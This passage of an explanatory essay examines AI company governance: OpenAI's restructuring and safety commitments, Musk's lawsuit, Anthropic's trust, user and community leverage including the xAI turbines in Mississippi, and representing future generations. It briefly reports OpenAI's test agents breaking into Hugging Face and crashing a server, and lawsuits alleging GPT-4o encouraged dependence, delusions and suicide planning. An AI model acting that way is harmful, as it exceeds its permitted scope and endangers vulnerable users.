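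The commitment that most changes the directors' duties requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. If delaying a dangerous model would cost shareholders $5 billion, an ordinary public benefit corporation's directors could weigh that loss against the danger, while OpenAI's must ignore the loss. On other questions, such as prices and lobbying, OpenAI's directors can balance interests as usual. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders don't know which decisions the stricter duty covers.

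Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but holders of two-thirds of the stock can also remove them, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Other investors could use this power to punish a director who puts the mission first, but it would be difficult. If the Foundation had opposed them with its original 26% stake, they would have needed about 90% of the remaining stock, and Microsoft could have blocked them by not taking part.

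### OpenAI's record after a year

Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in September, shortly before the first anniversary. The table combines its findings with one later appointment.

| Subject | Main commitment | Public record by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and must approve changes to the mission, major sales and most new voting stock | It still holds the Class N stock; no known breach |
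| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission | The rule is in the charter; Not For Private Gain doubts that OpenAI follows it |
| Safety committee | It can require changes to a model or halt its release | It has formally requested two delays |
| Separate directors | Within a year, two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board | OpenAI appointed the second in September |
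| Resources | The company gives the Foundation staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | No public sign of any staff who work on oversight |
| Notice | The Foundation tells California 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state | No known event has required notice |
| Meetings | Senior company staff are available to California's officials every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year | Nothing public |
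| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission every year | None by September; the first was due soon afterwards |

When the agreements took effect, a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, at first declined to discuss the committee's record. Under oath in May 2026, he said it had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony weakens Weissman's complaint, though Not For Private Gain notes that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

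The Hugging Face break-in was a harder test. On 27 June OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cybersecurity tests three days later. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the break-in, and questions whether it was putting safety first.

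Proving a breach would be difficult. The rule on safety decisions binds directors, and no public evidence shows that they knew about the warning signs in June. A director who considers only the mission can also make an honest mistake. A court would probably need evidence that the directors knew about the danger and put money or a launch date ahead of it. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), California is investigating the incident, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has been appointed as the Foundation's second separate director.

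### What the coalitions asked for

Two coalitions campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain, which includes lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, urged the attorneys general to block it. EyesOnOpenAI brings together more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. Neither coalition had an obvious right to sue, so both wrote to the attorneys general, who had that right.

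Not For Private Gain's main concerns fared as follows.

| Concern | OpenAI's plan in December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The mission outranks profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit controls the business | No | It appoints the board and can halt models, but no longer has management-level control |
| The nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence (AGI) once it exists | No | No |
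| OpenAI will stop competing and help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI first | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| The nonprofit receives a fair share | Roughly 9–19% of the company, based on reports | 26%, plus the right to more shares if the value rises tenfold within 15 years |
| Profits above the caps go to the nonprofit | No | No |

The coalition judged the outcome much better than the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It especially regretted that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI, because OpenAI had originally set up its business to pay for that work. It also warned that the right to extra shares could tempt the Foundation to favour speed when the public needs caution.

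It is hard to tell how much of this the coalitions won. OpenAI had already agreed to keep the nonprofit in control when Not For Private Gain sent a detailed letter on 12 May 2025, so the letter can't have caused the reversal. Many of the conditions settled over the next five months addressed concerns in the letter, but Jennings and Bonta had their own lawyers and might have asked for the same things anyway.

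EyesOnOpenAI has since turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales. It wants the SEC to pause OpenAI's planned listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully discloses the risks in its structure. The coalition argues, among other things, that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board, as two of its members explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). The SEC's job is to protect investors, so the coalition has had to present the charity's control as a risk to shareholders, although its own concern is the public.

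### Musk's lawsuit

Unlike the coalitions, Musk had a record of large gifts to OpenAI, totaling about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued, claiming that the money had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to share its technology openly and remain a nonprofit. He wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charity, Sam Altman removed from its board and an end to its for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

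In 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's case continued. She called whether a trust existed "a toss-up", but offered an early trial because an unlawful conversion could harm the public (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing because a donor's interest in a charity was not special enough, and because he had given up any interest by donating through intermediaries. Most of these were donor-advised funds, accounts whose owners take an immediate tax deduction and can then only advise on where the money goes. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university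 had never hired a qualified surgeon to fill the post. She also thought that shutting out everyone who gives through an intermediary would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

Her reasoning would help few people besides Musk. He could sue because he was a donor who said he had attached conditions to his gifts. A gift for a charity's general purposes doesn't normally create a trust, so someone who sent OpenAI $20 with no instructions would probably have no case. The nurse in Manila, who sent nothing, has even less basis to sue.

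Musk also had evidence that most plaintiffs would never obtain. In 2017 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in his private files that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Musk nevertheless dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). At the trial OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts came without conditions, that he had known about its plans, and that he was suing because he had failed to gain control of the company.

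On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The cut-off for the first claim was 5 August 2021, according to The American Bazaar. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms for OpenAI's for-profit arm in the summer of 2018, and OpenAI had announced the arm in March 2019.

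The jurors answered only questions about timing and never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, but no ruling on an appeal has been reported. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh thinks that appeals over time limits very rarely succeed because the rule is usually clear. By July, Musk was pursuing antitrust claims over OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

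Time limits on lawsuits make a company's mission harder to enforce, because the company can abandon it gradually. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed by degrees and that he couldn't have known the full extent until 2023. By the time a donor has enough evidence to sue, it may be too late. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so the state can wait longer than a donor can.

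### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust

No charity controls Anthropic, so the attorneys general do not have the same role there. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust created under a section of Delaware law for non-charitable trusts. Under the terms that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of Anthropic for long enough. Morley and colleagues did not give the required share or period.

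The people who can sue the trustees are therefore largely the people the trustees are supposed to restrain, so enforcement by stockholders protects better against excessive caution than against excessive risk. Investors would have a strong incentive to sue if the trustees blocked a profitable model without good reason, arguing that they had neglected the commercial half of their duty. But neither the founders nor most investors would be likely to complain if the trustees approved whatever the founders wanted.

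An investor who cares about the mission could still sue. Anthropic's founders have promised most of their stock to charity, and a foundation that received enough of it might care more about safety than about the share price. It would have to meet the trust agreement's ownership requirements to sue the trustees, but $2 million of stock would be enough to sue the directors for failing to balance the company's interests properly.

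### Whether attorneys general are enough

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence for leaving enforcement to attorneys general. OpenAI wanted to end its nonprofit's control, and two state attorneys general got it to change course without a trial. Musk spent almost two years in court without obtaining any of the remedies he wanted. Attorneys general can also weigh conflicting ideas of what helps the public, while a private plaintiff can pursue just his own. Musk owned a competitor, and OpenAI said his lawsuit was an attempt to slow it down.

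Critics doubt that a state office has the staff to supervise an AI company. The court in *Holt* recognised in 1964 that relying on the attorney general alone to supervise even ordinary charities had practical drawbacks. Jennings needed outside lawyers and bankers to analyse a single transaction, which suggests that her office lacked the expertise but could hire it. California can also make the Foundation pay for experts, but only to review events that require 21 days' notice, which don't include the release of a new model. If Bonta wanted a team of engineers to examine OpenAI's safety tests, he would have to find the money elsewhere.

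Lack of information is a more serious weakness, because more staff wouldn't fix it. The agreement states that the California Attorney General relied "solely" on what OpenAI told his office. His consent depends on OpenAI having omitted no important facts, which gives the company a reason to be honest but doesn't help him discover problems the company itself hasn't noticed. In July OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Officials who meet the company every quarter are unlikely to have found out sooner.

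Lawsuits can reveal information that private meetings don't. The public knows about the safety committee's two delays because Kolter had to testify in Musk's case. Bonta's office may have known already, but nothing from its meetings with OpenAI has been published. The office did confirm by July 2026, in reply to a records request from EyesOnOpenAI, that it was investigating the company.

Political independence is harder to judge. Voters in California and Delaware choose their attorneys general, while people in the other 48 states or overseas have no say. California's agreement mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefits from OpenAI, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of a move to Nevada, the same as for a change to its mission. Delaware earns much of its revenue from companies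 that choose to incorporate there. An official might worry that pushing OpenAI too hard would make it leave.

The agreement combined humanity's interests with those of Californians, and nobody represented the rest of the world separately. None of this shows that either official settled for less because of local interests. Bonta could have wanted OpenAI to stay in California partly because his authority over a charity is stronger when it operates there.

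Under California law, the attorney general can give a private party permission, known as relator status, to sue over a charity in the public's name. A coalition could then supply the lawyers and technical experts and question witnesses under oath, while the state screened out plaintiffs who only wanted to hurt a competitor. This would ease the shortage of staff and some of the shortage of information. But an attorney general reluctant to confront the company could refuse permission.

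## What customers and host communities can win without a vote

Customers who dislike what an AI company does can cancel their subscriptions, and residents who object to a data centre can speak against its permit. People who favour leaving votes with investors say that markets, courts and local government already protect both groups.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such protections in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, for example by switching to a competitor, and voice means staying and trying to change things by complaining, protesting or voting. Exit takes less effort, but managers who see customers leave may not learn why. Hirschman's first example was Nigeria's railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed with it. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most persistent critics.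 The railway could manage without their money because the government covered its losses. Complaints tend to work better when the people making them could leave but haven't yet.

A bank that buys AI for thousands of employees can both complain to the developer and take its business elsewhere. An individual user can leave easily, but her complaint alone counts for little. A homeowner beside a data centre can complain loudly, but she would have to move house to leave. A patient whose hospital shuts down after an attack that used an AI model may never have bought anything from the developer, in which case she has no business to withdraw.

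### A bank and a subscriber

A bank that spends $20 million a year on an AI company's models can negotiate how long each model will stay available, who may see its data and what it will receive if the service fails. About 83,000 people paying $20 a month would have to cancel together to cost the company as much as losing the bank.

Those subscribers have to accept standard terms. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for individual Americans sent most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opted out, and barred class actions. They also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid over the previous year. For most subscribers the cap was $240. A court might not apply it to a death or serious injury, but the cap would still discourage someone who had lost a month's work from suing.

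Large customers may bargain only for themselves. A bank, for example, wants a reliable and confidential service, and it might resist a safety delay that held up its own plans. Some customers want fewer limits, as the Pentagon did when it pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions. OpenAI's customers approached competitors in November 2023 to keep their service running.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Businesses that had built GPT-4o into their own software could keep using it, but ChatGPT's individual users lost it without warning. Many protested on social media and signed petitions. Some preferred GPT-4o's writing, while others said they had lost a companion. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it returned within a week. He also promised plenty of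 notice if OpenAI withdrew it again.

The protesters explained exactly what they missed, and subscribers could cancel if OpenAI ignored them. OpenAI could also restore GPT-4o easily, because it was still running the model for businesses. Users of the free version, who had no subscriptions to cancel, did not get GPT-4o back.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. At ChatGPT's size, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Business and university customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until April. OpenAI said the earlier complaints had helped it make later models warmer, so users did influence the product. The earlier protest also kept GPT-4o available for about six more months,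 but it gave users no lasting right to keep the model.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

Some families blame GPT-4o for deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him to depend on it and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI replied in court that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm.

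If the allegations are true, some of the qualities that made users want GPT-4o back also made it dangerous. A company that followed its most vocal customers could have kept a harmful product on sale. It would not have learned from cancellations or petitions about users who were too unwell to complain.

State attorneys general can seek court orders that protect many users at once, and users' arbitration agreements don't bind the states. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific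 protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

Lawsuits may already have changed the product. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. The timing suggests the case sped up their release, though press coverage of the death also put pressure on the company.

Courts can sometimes help people who were never customers. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. Her estate could sue because she was an identifiable victim, but it has to prove that the chatbot contributed to her death.

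### What a host community can decide

A data centre needs land, electricity and usually water, so its owner has to deal with public bodies that residents can influence.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow the building | City or county council, or a planning board | Speak at hearings, vote out councillors and, in some places, force a referendum |
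| Power supply and rates | The utility and its regulator | Object at rate hearings |
| Water use | A local utility or state agency | Challenge permits and supply agreements |
| Air pollution | A county or state agency, under federal law | Comment on draft permits, appeal and sue |
| What to train, how fast and for whom | The AI company and its customers | Nothing, as residents |

A town can refuse a data centre because of its noise, but its ordinary permits don't cover the models that will run inside. Residents who worried mainly about dangerous AI would have to object to traffic or water use, and the company could satisfy those objections without changing the AI. A refusal might delay a company short of computing power, but it would delay a useful medical model as much as a dangerous one.

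### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI dealt with regulators on both sides of the border between Tennessee and Mississippi, and residents had little say at the start on either side. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the company's first data centre, Colossus, in June 2024. Officials at the city's utility had signed nondisclosure agreements, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, who represented the district on the city council, learned of the project from the evening news, according to NPR (2024).

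xAI wanted 150 megawatts from the grid. Sink (2024), the utility's general counsel, wrote that neither the utility's board nor the city council had to approve the request before the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, could consider it. TVA approved it that November despite residents' concerns about pollution. "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes," its chief executive told reporters, as LPM (2024) recounts. TVA did require xAI to develop a way to use less power at times of peak demand.

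While xAI waited for more grid power, it ran gas turbines on trailers, which emit nitrogen oxides that irritate the lungs and help form smog. *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the company had operated as many as 35 turbines without pollution controls before the county health department issued a permit for 15 in July 2025. The department considered temporary turbines exempt from permits for 364 days. According to ProPublica, an xAI executive read a statement at one public meeting and left before residents could comment.

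The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed against the permit. Hundreds of people attended the seven-hour hearing in December 2025. The county's air pollution board, whose members the city and county mayors appoint, dismissed the appeal by six votes to one. By the time of the hearing, xAI no longer needed the temporary turbines that residents had complained about, and Tri-State Defender reports that their removal counted in the company's favour.

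The permit did strictly limit pollution by requiring all 15 turbines to use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

### The second plant, across the state line

xAI powered its next Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, from Southaven, Mississippi. It emailed the state's environmental department on 25 July 2025 and had an answer four days later. The department's letter, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), accepted that the turbines would be "mobile", because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would stay less than a year. The department concluded that they needed no air permit.

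xAI started with 18 turbines that August. It had 69 by the following July and had not notified the state before adding more, as Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports. Residents near the plant have brought a separate class action over noise that they say costs them sleep and lowers the value of their homes, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

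Residents got a public hearing on 41 permanent turbines. More than 200 people attended on 17 February 2026, and nobody spoke in favour, according to the NAACP (2026). Mississippi Free Press reports that the state's permit board unanimously approved the turbines three weeks later. The NAACP (2026) says the board met nearly three hours away on an election day, and that its members had received a 1,600-page record of objections only days before. xAI said the permit went beyond what the law required. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides, neither of which the state had required for the temporary turbines.

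The NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April, asking it to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a summary by lawyers on the case. The US Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit, arguing that it threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations (Mississippi Free Press, 2026). On 19 October the court ruled that the government could not simply dismiss a case citizens had brought, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

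Eleven days later Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines do not count as mobile sources and that the state's letter did not bind the court, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had written in January that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary, as the NAACP (2026) pointed out at the time.

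The state took four days to let xAI start. Residents waited 15 months for a judge to reject the state's reasoning, and her ruling only allowed the case to continue. The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million, a small fraction of what SpaceX, xAI's owner, raised when it listed in June. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be about $1.2 billion.

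The lawsuit may have helped to limit the plant's growth. In May 2026, when reporters asked about a limit, the department said only that it was "evaluating the situation". In July, Mississippi and xAI signed the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which barred new mobile turbines and set a retirement date for each existing one. But the order also declared that xAI had broken no state permitting rules, and it let 13 turbines stay longer than a year. That exception favoured cleaner turbines, since all 13 had SCR, but every turbine with SCR must retire by the end of 2026, while many without it can run until spring or summer 2027.

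### Who breathes the exhaust

*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite readings to map the pollution from Southaven. About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, and about three-quarters are Black. Mississippi allowed the turbines, so most of these residents could not vote for the officials responsible.

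Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles from the turbines cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, 82% of them outside Mississippi. The true number could be several times higher. They assumed that the turbines emit 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, based on the type and use of each machine. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) instead estimated 870 kg an hour from satellite readings, which they corrected against power plants with known emissions. The satellite estimate is about 19 times the rate expected from the permanent plant's permit, and the lower estimate is nearly five times that rate.

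State officials had little reason to require SCR if they counted only benefits to their own residents. Qiang and colleagues calculate that every $100 spent on SCR for a new turbine would prevent $149 to $162 of health damage nationwide over 30 years of use, but only $27 to $29 in Mississippi. Over a single year, the national benefit would be just $18. A state that counts only its own residents and assumes each turbine will stay only briefly will therefore reject equipment that is worth its cost to the country.

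Only 14 of the 69 mobile turbines in Southaven had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), while the Memphis permit required it on all 15. The same company installed much cleaner equipment where a regulator insisted on it, which is good evidence that outside rules can protect neighbours. However, Memphis residents also breathed uncontrolled exhaust until the regulator issued the permit.

### Projects that communities have stopped

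Residents have often been more successful when they opposed a data centre before it was built. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states in early 2026. The figures below from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, include delays, while those from the research firm Relae cover only cancellations.

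| Period | Counted by | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 cancelled, up from 7 a year earlier | $64 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Of the projects in the third row, local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Developers who withdrew may also have had trouble with financing or power supply, so opponents can't claim credit for every withdrawal with equal confidence.

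Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria on data centre construction in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first, according to Data Center Watch. Data centre measures were prominent on local ballots that November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI mattered in some local races and ballot measures but did not seem to decide many other votes. A referendum gives residents a vote on a company's plans, though it usually covers only one site or one town's rules.

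A developer can also move. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to its water use. The developer continued outside the city limits. The protest led to a cooling design that needed much less water, but many of the protesters had wanted to stop the project.

Opponents blocked or delayed 120 projects in the first half of 2026, but the industry as a whole kept growing. Over the same six months, the planned capacity of American gas plants meant to supply data centres directly nearly doubled to 189 gigawatts, according to a count that Qiang and colleagues cite. Developers will not build all of those plants, so the figure is a better measure of their ambitions than of what communities will eventually face.

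### A settlement in Michigan

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises specific benefits to a local government or community groups. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business recommends such agreements because a community can enforce them, but warns that the results depend on how much bargaining power the community has.

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a small rural township in Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data centre that Related Digital was planning for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued the township, which settled within weeks. Related Digital agreed to pay $8 million towards local fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million into a community fund. It also accepted limits on noise and agreed to use a cooling system that reuses its water.

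The $14 million is about 0.2% of the project's reported $7 billion cost. The township can ask a court to enforce the terms, but it gave up the outcome its board had voted for. A richer place might have kept fighting or demanded more.

Many companies offer benefits without negotiating an agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was spending $80 million on a water recycling plant and $35 million on a power substation in Memphis. That is far more than Saline Township received, but xAI chose the projects, and its own data centre also needs water and power. In Southaven, where residents said they could reach xAI only through the mayor, the company has promised sound walls and quieter turbines.

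### People who are neither customers nor neighbours

Customers and neighbours can win quite a lot when a harm is visible and close to them and someone is clearly responsible. They do worse when a company can act before they find out. The case for relying on markets, courts and local government to protect them is therefore strongest for problems such as noise, water use and a faulty subscription, and weaker for the Southaven turbines, which ran for more than a year while residents wrote letters, attended hearings and sued.

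Even pollution from a single plant reaches people who don't know they have anything to object to. Qiang and colleagues place about half of the estimated deaths more than 150 km from the turbines. Nobody will be able to identify which deaths the turbines caused, so no family can sue as Suzanne Adams's estate did. Relatives also have little reason to attend a permit hearing in Mississippi.

Sales and building permits give customers and host communities some leverage over an AI company, but no reliable way to challenge a training decision on behalf of people outside both groups. A hospital patient overseas, for example, cannot stop a developer from training a model that later helps attackers. Before an attack, customers may be happy with the model and the data centre's neighbours may have secured quiet cooling fans, so the company would lose neither sales nor building permits.

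### How to tell whether a board seat would help

A customer or resident on an AI company's board would be useful if she changed decisions that people can't change through contracts, permits or lawsuits, or changed other decisions sooner. Companies that volunteer to give her a seat are probably already more willing to listen, so comparing them with other companies would prove little. A law requiring community directors at data centre companies above a certain size, similar to Finland's law on worker representation, would allow a better test. Researchers could compare companies on either side of the threshold, in places with similar permit rules.

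If the companies with community directors installed SCR before regulators required it, or gave residents earlier notice of new turbines, that would be evidence that the seats help. Board minutes could show whether the director's objection had changed the plan. For customers, researchers could look at whether the company gave longer notice before withdrawing a model and fixed dangerous behaviour before anyone sued. They would need to measure both, because a director elected by GPT-4o's most devoted users might have won longer notice at the expense of fixing dangerous behaviour.

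If companies above and below the threshold made the same choices at the same time, the seats would have added little. A resident on xAI's board in July 2025 could have heard about the Southaven turbines before they arrived, but her duty of confidentiality might have kept her from warning her neighbours. If the law had required public notice and a permit before the first turbine started, the neighbours would have found out without anyone having a board seat.

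## Whether anyone can speak for future generations

Current residents of Southaven can at least attend a permit hearing, but someone born there in 2090 can only have a representative whom other people choose. Yet today's decisions about AI may affect her far more than the turbines affect current residents.

*The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, gives the standard account of what representatives do. Formally, people authorise someone to act for them and hold her to account afterwards, usually by voting her out if they are unhappy. A representative may also resemble the people she represents, or stand for them as a symbol, as a monarch does for a country. Pitkin thought a representative also had to act in people's interests and respond to them. If they object to her actions, she should change course or give them a good reason not to.

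Future people can't authorise, correct or remove a representative. A nurse in Manila today has no vote at OpenAI either, but she can say publicly that its directors have misunderstood what she needs. Someone born in 2090 won't be able to object until decades after the decision is made.

González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* compares future people to an unconscious patient. A doctor may operate without the patient's consent if the operation is in her interests, so protecting future people's interests might make up for their missing consent. The comparison is imperfect because a patient's family can usually tell the doctor what she would have wanted, and she may be able to sue if she recovers. It works better for needs almost everyone has, such as food, clean air and protection from pandemics, than for predicting how much privacy or economic growth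 people will want in 2090.

### Choices that settle who will exist

A stranger difficulty, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is that our decisions affect who will exist. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Suppose an AI company releases a model in 2028 and a translation agency closes as a result. One of the agency's translators moves to another city, meets someone there and has a daughter. If the company had waited two years, the translator would have stayed and that daughter would never have existed. Over several generations, small changes like this could give the world an almost entirely different population.

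Now suppose the early release leaves the world of 2150 poorer and less free, though life is still worth living. A woman born that year can't say that a delay would have made her better off, because without the early release she would not have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, it is still worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. He never found a theory that satisfied him for choices that also change how many people will live.

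Unlike most representatives, a representative of future people makes decisions that affect who her constituents will be. So she can't promise to make particular individuals better off, but she can defend a standard of living for whoever is born.

González-Ricoy sets the non-identity problem aside and recommends a standard of this kind. He thinks we owe children who are already alive equality with ourselves, and owe the unborn enough to meet a minimum, such as their basic needs. Making distant generations exactly as well off as we are would require knowing their technology and tastes, while a minimum is easier to define. Critics reply that we owe more than this, since we should help people above the minimum when we can do so with almost no sacrifice. A minimum for everyone who is born also gives no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of the unborn, because nobody would be left below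 it. A representative who wanted to prevent extinction would need another argument, such as that it would kill everyone alive at the time.

### Designs for a representative

González-Ricoy and Gosseries (2016), in *Designing institutions for future generations*, distinguish between institutions set up specifically to protect the future and ordinary institutions that can help protect it incidentally. Their book, *Institutions for Future Generations*, includes a chapter by Virginie Pérotin on democratic firms as long-term assets. Giving workers votes might therefore help future people even if no director has the job of representing future generations.

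A commissioner or ombudsman is an independent official who investigates and advises, and can sometimes delay a decision. She doesn't have to win the next election, so she has less reason to favour quick results. But González-Ricoy points out that independence doesn't give her a reason to favour long-term ones. Central bankers and judges are also protected from voters, and their goals seem no less partisan than other people's.

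Another design reserves seats for representatives of future generations. In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed that environmental activists elect some members of parliament from among themselves to fill this role. These members would answer to voters, but the voters would be today's activists. González-Ricoy asks why environmentalists should be more far-sighted than others about schools or poverty. An AI company could similarly let safety organisations elect a director, who might know a lot about catastrophic risks but little about whether faster medical research would help people in 2090.

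John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose an upper house of parliament for future generations. A law would need the approval of both houses. Most members of the upper house would be randomly selected citizens, perhaps with some randomly selected experts, and the house would set measurable long-term goals. Decades later, the size of the members' pensions would depend on whether the country had met those goals or on how a later upper house judged their work. The members of that later house would know that their own successors would judge them, which might encourage each house to look further ahead than its members' lifetimes.

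The pensions would work better for slow, visible problems such as public debt than for rare disasters. If a law raised the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, the pension of a member who supported it would still have a 99% chance of escaping the consequences. John and MacAskill call the proposal speculative and say it would need a culture more concerned with the long term than any modern nation has.

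People can also put money or power into a trust with a fixed purpose. González-Ricoy generally prefers rules of this kind, including constitutional clauses and earmarked taxes, to independent officials, because the public can more easily see when someone breaks them. He cites survey experiments by Jacobs and Matthews in which binding rules increased public support for long-term investments, but handing authority to an independent body had no observable effect. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) combines both approaches, since independent trustees interpret a fixed purpose.

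A fixed purpose can also constrain the people it is meant to help. Thomas Jefferson worried that constitutions let one generation rule the next. If changing a rule requires a two-thirds majority, 60% of the people alive in 2060 could oppose the rule and still have to live under it.

Finally, people alive today can stand in for future generations. John and MacAskill propose permanent futures assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens, who would advise the government on their behalf. Members would serve for about two years and earn roughly what legislators do. Unlike the members of Ireland's assembly on abortion, who mostly spoke for people like themselves, they would have to speak for people they could never meet.

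### An experiment with an imaginary future generation

In 2014 researchers at Kochi University of Technology in Japan tested whether one person speaking for future generations could change a group's decision. They divided 180 students into 12 chains of five groups, with three students in each group. The groups in a chain took turns in order, like successive generations.

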